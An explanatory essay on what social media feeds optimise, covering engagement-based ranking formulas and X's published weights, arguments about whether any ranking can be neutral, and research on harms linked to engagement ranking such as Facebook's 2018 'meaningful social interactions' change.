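# What a social media feed should optimise: ranking objectives and their alternatives

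## What is a feed's objective, and how does the software carry it out?

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter) shows a user on opening the app. People publish far more than any one user has time to see, even from the accounts that user follows. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a company figure that Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds by 2016. Users will never reach most of the posts further down, so the platform needs a rule for which posts go at the top. On the large platforms, software scores each available post for the particular user and sorts the posts by score. The feed's objective is the quantity that engineers have built this ranking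 to maximise.

On most large platforms, the feed's objective is mainly predicted engagement. Engagement is what a user does with a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. Companies ultimately care about advertising revenue and retention, which is whether users keep coming back over weeks and months, but engagement has the advantage of giving feedback on every post.

Ranking came to social media gradually. Early feeds were chronological, listing posts from followed accounts with the newest first. By 2010 Facebook was instead ordering posts with EdgeRank, a hand-written formula that combined the user's closeness to the poster with a weight for the type of post (photos counted for more than text) and marked posts down as they aged. Machine learning replaced it soon afterwards. YouTube, which had ranked videos by clicks, switched in 2012 to a mixture of clicks and watch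 time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, records that Instagram and Twitter turned to predicted engagement in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. TikTok, launched in 2016, went furthest, with a main feed that draws on videos from anywhere on the platform and depends little on whom the user follows. By 2023 Facebook and Instagram were moving in the same direction.

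### From thousands of posts to one screen

X is the easiest platform to describe in detail because it has published much of its code, first in 2023 and more fully since. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version from the finished feed back to its inputs, but found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. A further release in August 2026 added the ranking weights and much of the filtering code, though nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs the published code. Narayanan judges that the other platforms' systems are far more alike than different.

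Scoring every post on the platform for every user would take too long, so the software first runs a quick, rough search to pick out a pool of candidates. In the version that Bekavac and Mayer audited, the pool holds about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests pick the rest from other accounts. A post outside the pool can't appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

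A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. It finds patterns in how similar people responded to similar posts. Similarity is based mostly on past behaviour, so two users are alike if they have engaged with many of the same things. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates behavioural records on more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, people are hard to predict. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over one in twenty.

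X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August 2026 code. Some concern welcome actions, such as liking, replying, copying the link or following the author. Others concern unwelcome ones: muting, blocking, reporting and pressing "not interested". A few are amounts instead of probabilities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking.

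### The ranking formula

Sixty numbers per post do not yet give an order. To get one, the platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action (a like, say), w₁ is the weight on that action, and so on through the list. This weighted sum is the ranking formula, which the industry calls a "value model". *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the predictions from the weights. The predictions are forecasts of how users will react, and they can be right or wrong. The weights are the platform's judgments of how much each reaction is worth. More data will improve the forecasts, but it cannot settle the weights until somebody has decided what the weights are for.

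An invented example shows how much hangs on that judgment. Two posts compete for the top of a feed. Post A is a friend's news and post B is an angry political post. Besides likes and comments, the model predicts whether the user, if asked, would call the post worth their time. (The probabilities are larger and rounder than real ones.)

| | Post A: friend's news | Post B: angry political post |
|---|---|---|
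| Chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Chance of a "worth my time" answer | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score with weight 1 on likes and 1 on comments | **0.12** | 0.11 |
| Score with weight 1 on likes and 15 on comments | 0.40 | **0.95** |
| The same, plus weight 2 on the survey answer | **1.80** | 1.55 |

With equal weights, the friend's news scores slightly higher. Raising the weight on comments to 15 puts the political post well ahead, with a score of 0.05 + 15 × 0.06 = 0.95, though any comment weight above 1.25 would put it ahead. Adding the survey answer with a weight of 2 returns the friend's news to the top, as would any survey weight above 1.375. The model's predictions about this user are the same in all three cases, so the ranking changes only because the objective does.

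The example also contains two ideas of what a person wants. Likes and comments are evidence of revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from their behaviour. The survey answer is a stated preference, which is what the person says they want when asked. The two conflict when a user stops to argue under post B but would afterwards call it a waste of time, and the weights determine how much each one counts.

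A weight of 15 on comments is realistic. When Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" formula in 2018, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like; in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply was down to 5, as Li and Gao note. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian trade press, lists more of X's weights: 1 for a repost, 20 for copying the link to pass it on, −31.2 for blocking the author and −234 for reporting the post.

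The weight on reports multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. After that release many people misread the formula and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X's engineers added a comment to the code to explain why this is wrong. The large weight mostly makes up for how rare reports are, since on average the predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. If a viewer has a 0.05 chance of liking a post and a 0.00005 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

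Platforms change these weights often, so any published table of them is accurate only for a particular time. By the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter had already revised its 2023 file once. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one reader's running log of X's code, records the weight on "not interested" changing from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, in four steps.

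The formula can also be something other than a plain sum. In a sum, a strong forecast for one action makes up for weak forecasts for others, so a post can rank high because of expected likes and reposts even if hardly anyone is likely to reply. Li and Gao propose scaling down a post's score unless its predicted replies and quotes pass a threshold. Engineers also add preferences to the formula by hand. Facebook adjusted its 2018 formula by how close the user was to the poster, to favour friends and family. X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other.

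### Filters and diversity rules

The order of scores is still not the order on the screen. Before scoring, X's software throws out duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. After scoring, it applies a series of corrections, which JOPR sets out with their values:

- Several posts by one author lose ground to the rest. The best keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5% of it, the third about 44%, and the share never drops below 25%.
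- Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
- A final reshuffle separates posts that are too much alike.

Such rules can change the order the formula produces. In the last row of the example, post A leads post B, the political post, by 1.80 to 1.55. If the friend who wrote A has another post with a higher score, A counts as that friend's second post and its score falls to 1.125, below B's. Even if B came from a stranger and kept only 75% of its score, it would still rank above A, at 1.16.

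The software then runs separate safety checks to determine whether a post may appear. X applies stricter checks to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can appear in the feeds of its author's followers but not in anyone else's. The software picks 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the other 15 to replace any that fail a late check. It adds advertisements last.

### Four senses of "maximise"

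Critics and companies often mean different things when they talk about what a platform "maximises". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a measure can serve as an objective.

| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline") | A total that a whole company or a large team tries to raise | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
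| Team goal ("holdback") | The effect of a team's changes over 6 to 12 months, compared with users who did not receive them | Change in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch test | The effect of one change over one or two weeks, which informs the decision to release it | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula ("value function") | The predictions that the software adds up for each post | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

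The team goal relies on a holdback experiment, in which the company keeps some users on an older or different version for months and compares them with everyone else. A launch test makes the same kind of comparison over a shorter period. For example, when TikTok's engineers added a new way of gathering candidates for one category of content, they compared users who had it with users who did not. According to the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), engagement rose 4.15% within the category and about 0.01% overall.

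Objectives at different levels can conflict. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Three weeks later, watch time was down by 0.5%, which would look like a failure in a short launch test. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the comparison group's. A platform's ranking formula may therefore maximise engagement even if the company has a different goal, and the two objectives can lead to different decisions about the same change.

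Cunningham and colleagues report that finding the weights that produce the most retention is a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Experiments would have to be large, long and very numerous, so a platform can try only a small part of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but in them the effect of what users saw is hard to separate from differences between the users.

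### What a platform can measure

The same paper sorts the available signals into six classes. Four of them describe a particular post, so a ranking formula can use them directly. Engagement is the most plentiful. A quality score rates a post on qualities such as spam, toxicity or how informative it is, regardless of who is viewing it. An item-level survey asks a user about one post, such as whether it was worth their time. Platforms survey a small random sample of users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. A figure like the 0.70 in the example would come from such a model. User controls are settings and buttons that people use to change their own feed, such as follow, block, mute and "see less like this". A like counts as engagement rather than a control because it is a social act that other people can see.

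The other two classes, retention and user-level surveys, measure users rather than individual posts, so a platform mostly uses them to judge a ranking after people have used it. User-level surveys ask about someone's overall experience or attitudes, including satisfaction with the app, well-being and political feeling.

Research on feeds and politics focuses heavily on one such attitude, affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees.

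Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely people, or posts, differ from one another on a scale. When scores form a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. If thermometer ratings of the opposing party have an SD of 20 degrees, a feed that raises them by 2 degrees has an effect of 0.1 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the population past about 4% of the others.

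## Can a feed be ranked without favouring anything?

A ranking formula contains somebody's judgment of what each reaction is worth. One response is to ask for a feed with no such judgment in it, which would treat all posts alike. A short argument says that this is impossible:

1. There are more posts than a user will look at.
2. A post's position changes how likely the user is to see it and respond to it.
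3. Any rule for assigning positions gives better ones, on average, to posts or authors with certain features.
4. So any rule systematically favours some content.

To "favour" content here means only that it ends up with more attention than other content. Nobody need have intended it.

The first premise is clearly true of the large platforms. It would be false for someone who follows six people and reads everything they write, but the order hardly matters to that person. The claims about position and about rules need more support.

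### Does a higher place get a post more attention?

On a live platform, the software puts the posts it predicts will do well at the top, so comparing them with posts lower down mixes the effect of position with the appeal of the posts. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, separated the two using screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, with ten posts to a screen. They rotated the order so that each post appeared in every position for some participants. The 585 participants, all American Reddit users, saw three screens each and had two minutes per screen to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about.

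The odds of participants picking a post were about 40% lower in places six to ten than in first place. They picked the post in first place on about 36% of screens and the post in ninth place on about 22%. When asked how they had chosen, 94% named the content of the post and only 4.6% named its position. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged a post to be.

This was probably a mild test, because all ten posts were on one still page and everyone had to choose something. People using a real feed stop scrolling and never see the posts further down.

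Position also affects the data that platforms learn from. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a user who engages with the first, third and sixth of ten posts. The platform has to work out how much of this engagement came from the user liking the posts and how much from their position on the screen. If it underestimates the effect of position, it will treat a post that did well because it was near the top as one that deserves to be there.

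### How early popularity feeds on itself

The Music Lab experiment measured how strong such a loop can be. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through an American site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so if success depended only on the songs, each song should have ended up nearly as popular in one world as in another.

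The researchers ran this twice. In the first experiment, each visitor to a world saw the songs in a random order, with download counts beside them. In the second, the songs were in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the figures for both. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are downloaded equally and close to 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads.

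| | Experiment 1: random order, counts visible | Experiment 2: most downloaded first, counts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient was only 0.19 in the independent group of the second experiment. Even the most equal sorted world was more unequal than any randomly ordered world.

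The most popular songs also differed from world to world. The gap between a song's market shares in two different worlds was on average about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, though chance could just about explain the increase (p ≈ 0.06). Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

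A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, produced about as much inequality as the second but less unpredictability. Salganik and Watts suspect the unpredictability fell because these participants listened to twice as many songs each, so a good song was less likely to go unnoticed. If that is right, luck should matter most in a feed where people rarely look past the first few posts.

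Music Lab can't separate the effect of a song's place in the list from that of people copying each other, because the sorted column strengthened both. In the Reddit experiment, which partly separates the two, Chan and colleagues hid vote and comment counts from about half their participants. This made no clear difference to what people picked, while position mattered whether or not the counts were shown. Position seems to have a considerable effect by itself, at least among posts that are already popular.

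Resharing can turn small differences in visibility into large differences in reach. In a simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan lowered the chance that users would notice a post their contacts had reshared. A 10% reduction hardly changed how many people the post reached, but a 20% reduction cut its reach to a tenth. The model is very simple and the exact figures mean little, but it shows why a slight demotion can sometimes remove most of a post's audience.

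### Four rules that look neutral

To see whether any rule can allocate positions evenly, suppose a user follows three accounts. A brand posts 20 times a day, a news outlet posts 10 times and a friend posts once, all at random times. The user opens the app at the end of the day and looks at ten posts.

With the newest posts first, the user sees the last ten of the day's 31. Since the posting times are random, each post, including the friend's, has a 10 in 31 chance (about 32%) of being among them. The brand can expect 20 × 10/31 ≈ 6.5 of the ten slots, or 65%. If the brand doubles its output to 40 posts a day, its share rises to 78% and the friend's chance falls to 20%. When posting times are not random, this order also favours whoever posts just before the user looks.

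Putting the 31 posts in random order removes that timing advantage but doesn't change the expected shares, because 20 of them are still the brand's posts.

Ranking by popularity is likely to be worse for the friend, whose 200 followers cannot produce as many likes as the brand's 200,000. It favours accounts that already have a large audience and posts that have been up long enough to collect likes. Music Lab suggests that it also favours whatever happened to do well early.

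The platform could instead give each account an equal number of slots, or fewer if the account doesn't have enough posts to fill them. The friend's single post would then always appear, and the brand and the news outlet would split the other nine slots.

| Rule | Brand (20 posts) | News outlet (10 posts) | Friend (1 post) | Chance that any given post appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 6.5 slots | 3.2 slots | 0.3 slots | 32% for every post |
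| Random order | 6.5 slots | 3.2 slots | 0.3 slots | 32% for every post |
| Equal space per account | 4.5 slots | 4.5 slots | 1 slot | Brand 22.5%, news outlet 45%, friend 100% |

Equal space favours people who post rarely. It also gives the brand a new way to gain space, by opening a second account and dividing its posts between the two. Three busy accounts would then share the nine slots, and the brand would have six of them instead of 4.5.

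Random order is the most promising counterexample to the claim that every ranking rule favours certain features. It gives every post the same chance of a high position, whatever the post's features. If posts were the only thing worth counting, the claim would be false.

But people also care how much space each account gets, and giving posts equal space conflicts with giving accounts equal space. If every post has the same expected space, an account's expected space is proportional to its number of posts, so accounts are equal only if they all post equally often. Trying to equalise space by topic or political side adds similar conflicts. Somebody also has to decide whether a random draw includes only posts from accounts the user follows or everything on the platform, including spam.

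A ranking rule can be even-handed by one measure, but in practice not by every measure at once, and choosing the measure is itself a judgment about what matters. The argument therefore supports a slightly weaker claim than "no ranking is neutral".

### What "neutral" can mean

People who disagree about whether a feed is neutral often mean different things by "neutral". They may be judging its effect (whether all kinds of content get equal attention), its aim (whether anyone chose the ranking rule to help some content over the rest) or its procedure (whether the software applies the same steps to every post, without checking who wrote it or which side it takes).

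The argument rules out only a feed whose effects are even by every measure. A neutral procedure, which applies the same rule to every author, is easy to achieve. Newest-first order is one example, and an engagement formula with the same weights for everyone is another. A company can therefore truthfully say that its software treats everyone alike even when a few accounts get most of the attention.

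A company can also be neutral in its aim, but this means less once it has measured what its ranking rule does. An engineer might choose newest-first order because it is simple, without thinking about brands. If a test later shows that brands fill 65% of the feed and the company keeps the rule, it may still not be aiming to help brands, but it has accepted that the rule helps them.

### Amplified compared with what?

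The same difficulty affects the word "amplification", which means the extra reach that a ranking gives a post. To measure that extra reach, somebody must first specify how much reach the post would otherwise have had.

Suppose an engagement ranking gives the brand in the example 5.5 of the ten slots. That is 15% less than the 6.5 or so it had in the newest-first feed, but 22% more than the 4.5 it had with equal space per account, so whether the ranking has cut or amplified the brand's reach depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a feed of only followed accounts, any post from a stranger would count as amplified, however rarely it appeared.

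Researchers can avoid the confusion by naming the baseline, as in "20% more reach than in a chronological feed". That measurement is valid, but it doesn't show that the chronological amount was the right one. A chronological feed on today's platforms also still reflects the effects of ranking, because many users found the accounts they follow through recommendations, and many authors learned to write posts that an engagement ranking would reward.

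### Does unavoidable influence permit deliberate steering?

Some people conclude that, because every feed influences what people see, the platform may as well choose the influence that does the most good. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument of this kind, about public policy. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) argues that people's choices inevitably depend on default rules, how the options are framed and where people start, so institutions should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Sunstein (2024) still holds that some "choice architecture", the design of the setting in which people choose, is inevitable, since any store has a design.

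A standard example is a school cafeteria whose manager knows that students tend to take the food they notice first. She could arrange the food to make the most profit, arrange it at random, promote what she thinks is best for the students, or promote what the students themselves think is best for them. Whatever she does, some food will be at the front. A platform has similar options: it can rank posts for revenue, at random, by civic or moral values, or by what users say they want.

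The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that planned influence is different from influence nobody designed. Even if people would have chosen just as badly without interference, they wrote, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). Gingerich (2015) quotes a stronger claim of theirs, that so far as such methods are attempts to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation, they are on the face of it as threatening to liberty as open coercion. A platform that pushes a friend's post down to make room for something better for the user has decided that the user should hear less from that friend, whereas in a newest-first feed the post often gets lost without anybody deciding this.

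The objection exposes a real gap in the argument, and Ivanković and Moles (2025) concede much of it in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*. They say it is true but trivial that surroundings influence choices. It does not follow that anyone has to steer people for their own good, as the profit-making and random cafeterias show. They defend the narrower claim that if a designer can reliably predict the effects of every available arrangement, including the existing one, leaving things alone has no moral advantage over changing them.

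They support this with a story about Carolyn's successor. After a customer complains of manipulation, the school dismisses Carolyn, and untrained staff happen to lay out the food almost exactly as she had. The next manager, James, knows as much about behaviour as Carolyn did, sees what the layout does and leaves it alone. It is hard to see how the customer could have a valid complaint against Carolyn but not against James. The customer would have a valid complaint against Naïve Bill, a beginner who understands the effects of only one arrangement and chooses to try it out on people, because Bill could have avoided steering anyone.

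Carolyn needs to predict only how a group will behave, not what each student will eat, and platforms constantly make predictions of this kind using launch tests and holdback experiments. For clicks and viewing time they are in Carolyn's position, and they can't excuse a harmful default by saying that they never changed it. They know much less about how a ranking affects well-being or political feeling. On those effects a platform may be closer to Bill, and Hausman and Welch's complaint would still apply to it.

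Knowing about an influence does not always enable people to resist it, because their attention is limited and they cannot examine every setting where they make choices. Ivanković and Moles imagine a student who reads the cafeteria's warning posters for a few days and then gets busy with exams. Few of the Reddit participants named position as a reason for their choices, which suggests that the same limit applies to feeds.

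A random layout is a more serious option, because it puts nobody under a designer's control. Ivanković and Moles accept that this sometimes works, but they find it hard to imagine a randomised park or cafeteria. A few lines of code can shuffle a feed, however, which leaves their other objection. A fully random layout will sometimes be harmful, and once the designer excludes harmful layouts, they ask why the designer shouldn't exclude useless ones too.

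Almost everyone can accept a rule against spam, but people disagree deeply about which honest posts deserve attention. A platform might therefore have good grounds for filtering spam without making that further judgment. This is compatible with Ivanković and Moles's view, since they allow that a designer may need reasons that the people affected could accept.

Designers also can't use their argument to decide what a feed should optimise. It answers the complaint that a knowledgeable platform arranges posts with their effects in mind, but users can still object to the effects. A company that ranks for advertising revenue can use the argument as easily as one that ranks for civic value. Whether either company has wronged its users depends on what the ranking does to them and whether the company had any right to decide for them.

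## Why do platforms rank for engagement, and what harm has been measured?

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are free to use and earn most of their money from advertising. In 2024 adverts brought in about 98% of the revenue of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. A platform's income from one user is roughly:

income = minutes spent × adverts per minute × average price of an advert

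Suppose someone spends 900 minutes a month in an app that shows one advert a minute, at an average price of half a cent each. The platform earns $4.50 a month from that person. If a better ranking keeps them in the app 10% longer, the platform earns $4.95 without showing adverts more often. Engagement can also raise the price of each advert, because a record of what people click and watch helps the platform predict which adverts will work on them.

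Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that ranking posts by the income they will eventually bring in, instead of by engagement, is impractical because nobody has a good way to connect the choice of one post to its long-term results. A user who looks at 200 posts a day generates 6,000 records of engagement in a month, but only one record of whether they were still using the app the month after. Engagement also changes fast enough for a launch test to detect the difference.

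Platforms have good evidence that ranking for engagement increases use. Several have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back.

Ranking for engagement and ranking for revenue can still favour different choices. If the platform in the example shows 10% more adverts per minute and the user responds by spending 4% less time there, engagement falls but income rises to $4.75. A click on a link to another website is engagement, but it takes the user away from the adverts. Elon Musk, X's owner, gave this as the reason posts with links get less attention on X, writing, "Our algorithm tries to optimize time spent on X" (Axios, *Musk says X discourages links in posts*, 2023). A furious argument may hold users' attention but drive away companies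 that don't want their brand beside it.

### Would more competition help?

Cooper and Arnao, two technology-policy researchers at Georgetown University, argue in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that social media companies largely escape the risk most businesses face of losing customers they annoy. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, and more users also provide more data for targeting adverts. New platforms lack both advantages, so people stay where their friends are, even if they would prefer another app's design. Because users pay nothing, a platform tries to earn more by becoming more valuable to advertisers rather than by raising prices for users. Its few large rivals also depend on advertising and have the same incentive.

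One objection is that TikTok grew enormously from 2020 onwards, with a new kind of feed, in a market that newcomers supposedly could not enter. Cooper and Arnao reply that the new feed maximised predicted engagement more effectively, which helped advertisers far more than users.

That reply weakens their case a little. YouTube and Instagram responded to TikTok by building similar feeds, so more competition among companies that all sell advertising might just produce ranking that is better at driving engagement. Competition would help more if some rivals made money another way, or if users could tell in advance which feed they would be glad to have used.

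Even without strong rivals, platforms have some reason to care about quality, because people can use social media less. Facebook once took a random group of users and removed many of the quality scores from their ranking, especially those that pushed down clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A one-month test would have missed this decline. Cunningham and colleagues cite the experiment among their evidence that quality scores often increase retention.

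### Clicks, watch time and posts read to the end

When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, video makers used misleading titles and sexualised preview images to attract them, so YouTube added watch time to the ranking in 2012.

Suppose 10% of the people who see a video's lurid preview image click on it, but they watch for 30 seconds on average. A second video attracts only 4%, who watch for five minutes on average. The first video would rank higher by clicks, but the second would rank higher by expected watch time. For each person who sees the preview, the first video gets 0.10 × 30 = 3 seconds of watch time and the second gets 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds.

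Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube made the change, according to a 2021 company post by Cristos Goodrow, who ran the engineering of its recommendations. Retention rose in the longer run. The new measure was better for viewers who had been tricked into clicking, but it also suited YouTube, whose advertising revenue depends on how long people watch. The change is therefore little evidence of what YouTube would do if its interests conflicted with those of viewers.

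Ranking by total minutes watched favours long videos. TikTok gives weight to whether people watch a video to the end, which favours short ones. Narayanan suggests this may be why clips under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after it allowed longer ones.

X has also been moving towards time spent as its measure. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk judges the company by the total seconds people spend in its phone apps, which he calls the "hardest to game" figure. Bots can inflate a count of daily users just by logging in, but time spent in the apps is harder for them to fake.

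In an October 2026 post on X, Musk announced two changes to the platform's ranking. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), one improves predictions of how long a user will look at a post, and the other identifies posts that people read from beginning to end. X did not explain when the changes would reach users or how much weight they would have relative to likes and replies. Both IBTimes UK and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* contrasted the new signals with familiar ones such as likes and reposts. But reading time is also a form of engagement, and users still do not get to say whether the reading was worthwhile.

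The code that X has published since then gives time spent a modest weight. Mick's log for early December lists a bonus of 0.385 for opening a post and staying at least ten seconds, compared with 0.708 for a like. The formula also includes a score for finishing a video, but its weight is zero. The same release shows that X now labels posts that fish for replies, to counter people who have learned to exploit the formula. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such a post will not count towards its rank. Mick could not confirm that this penalty is active because one switch is missing from the public code.

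Americans' time on X rose by almost 40% in the second half of 2026, while time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok hardly changed. These figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that helped fund Musk's takeover of Twitter. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) notes that the rise began around July, three months before Musk's announcement. The analyst considered the football World Cup, international tensions and the American elections, found that none alone explained the pattern, and did not rule out a fault in the data. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether people were happier with what they saw.

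### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook made the best-documented attempt by a large platform to rank for a better kind of engagement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts that start conversations between friends and family over articles and videos that people consume passively. He said research had linked contact with close friends to well-being, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

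The company also had a commercial motive. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the platform if nobody talked there. Jeff Horwitz and Keach Hagey reported this from internal documents in a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*.

"Meaningful social interactions" became a company goal and a ranking formula. In an early version, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth 5 likes, and a substantial comment or a reshare was worth 30. The formula did not account for tone, so an insult long enough to count as substantial scored the same as a message of congratulations.

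Publishers noticed within months. Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook about a BuzzFeed post listing things white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

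Political parties in Europe told Facebook much the same. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new formula. Facebook's researchers recorded in 2019 that parties in several countries worried about the long-term effects on democracy. The parties had an interest in blaming the platform for their own attacks, and there was no comparison group of parties on the old formula. But their accounts are rare direct testimony that a ranking change led them to change what they published.

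Cunningham and colleagues report that user satisfaction rose by only 0.5%, and that a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. Improving well-being was the public reason for the change, so the result is disappointing. It also counts against the claim that the formula made the average user miserable.

Facebook's own data scientists found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2020 a team proposed removing the part of the ranking formula that rewarded posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. The company had already done this for political and health posts, but according to an internal account of a meeting about the proposal, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to all posts if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the company's measure of good conversation. By then the company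 was treating that measure as a goal to protect, even when staff said it was rewarding the wrong kind of conversation.

Facebook reduced the weights in stages, and in September 2020 it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, with no drop in their activity. In 2021, Facebook also stopped giving political posts any credit for predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also rank political and health posts by different rules from other posts.

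### Does engagement favour worse posts?

Facebook's experience suggests that a feed ranked by engagement will favour hostile and low-quality posts. Outside researchers have mostly tested this by looking at which posts people share.

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words referring to the poster's own political side and to the opposing side. Users shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about the poster's own side. References to the opposing side predicted sharing nearly five times as strongly as negative words did. On Facebook, posts about the opposing side drew especially many "angry" reactions.

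Other studies also link emotion to sharing, but they suggest anger is less distinctive. A 2021 meta-analysis of Twitter studies found that each extra word combining morality and emotion went with a 12% higher chance of sharing. Among Mexican front-page news articles on Facebook, those with many "angry" reactions had 21% more reshares, but "love", "sad" and "wow" reactions also went with more resharing.

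All of these findings are correlations between a post's wording and what users did with it. Posts that attack opponents may be more common during scandals and elections, when people share more of everything. The ranking may also have shown those posts to more people, in which case the shares partly reflect the ranking process that researchers want to explain.

The companies' internal findings are less exposed to that problem because the companies can see how often each post appeared. Facebook asked samples of users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, received more "bad for the world" answers than average and fewer "good for the world" ones. A 2019 analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by Facebook's scoring system. Between 60% and 80% of the posts on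 the lists of most-viewed content that Facebook published in 2021 and 2022 failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied the material from elsewhere.

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to treat even these figures with care. Suppose the software adds an engagement score to a quality score and shows only posts with a high total. A low-quality post must then be more engaging than a high-quality one to be shown. Among the posts that users see, engagement and quality will therefore appear negatively related, even if they are unrelated across all posts. The industry staff at the workshop knew about this effect and still thought the negative relationship was real and often large, particularly for political and health posts. It is not universal, and in two experiments a chronological feed contained more low-quality material than the normal feed, which used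 quality scores in its ranking.

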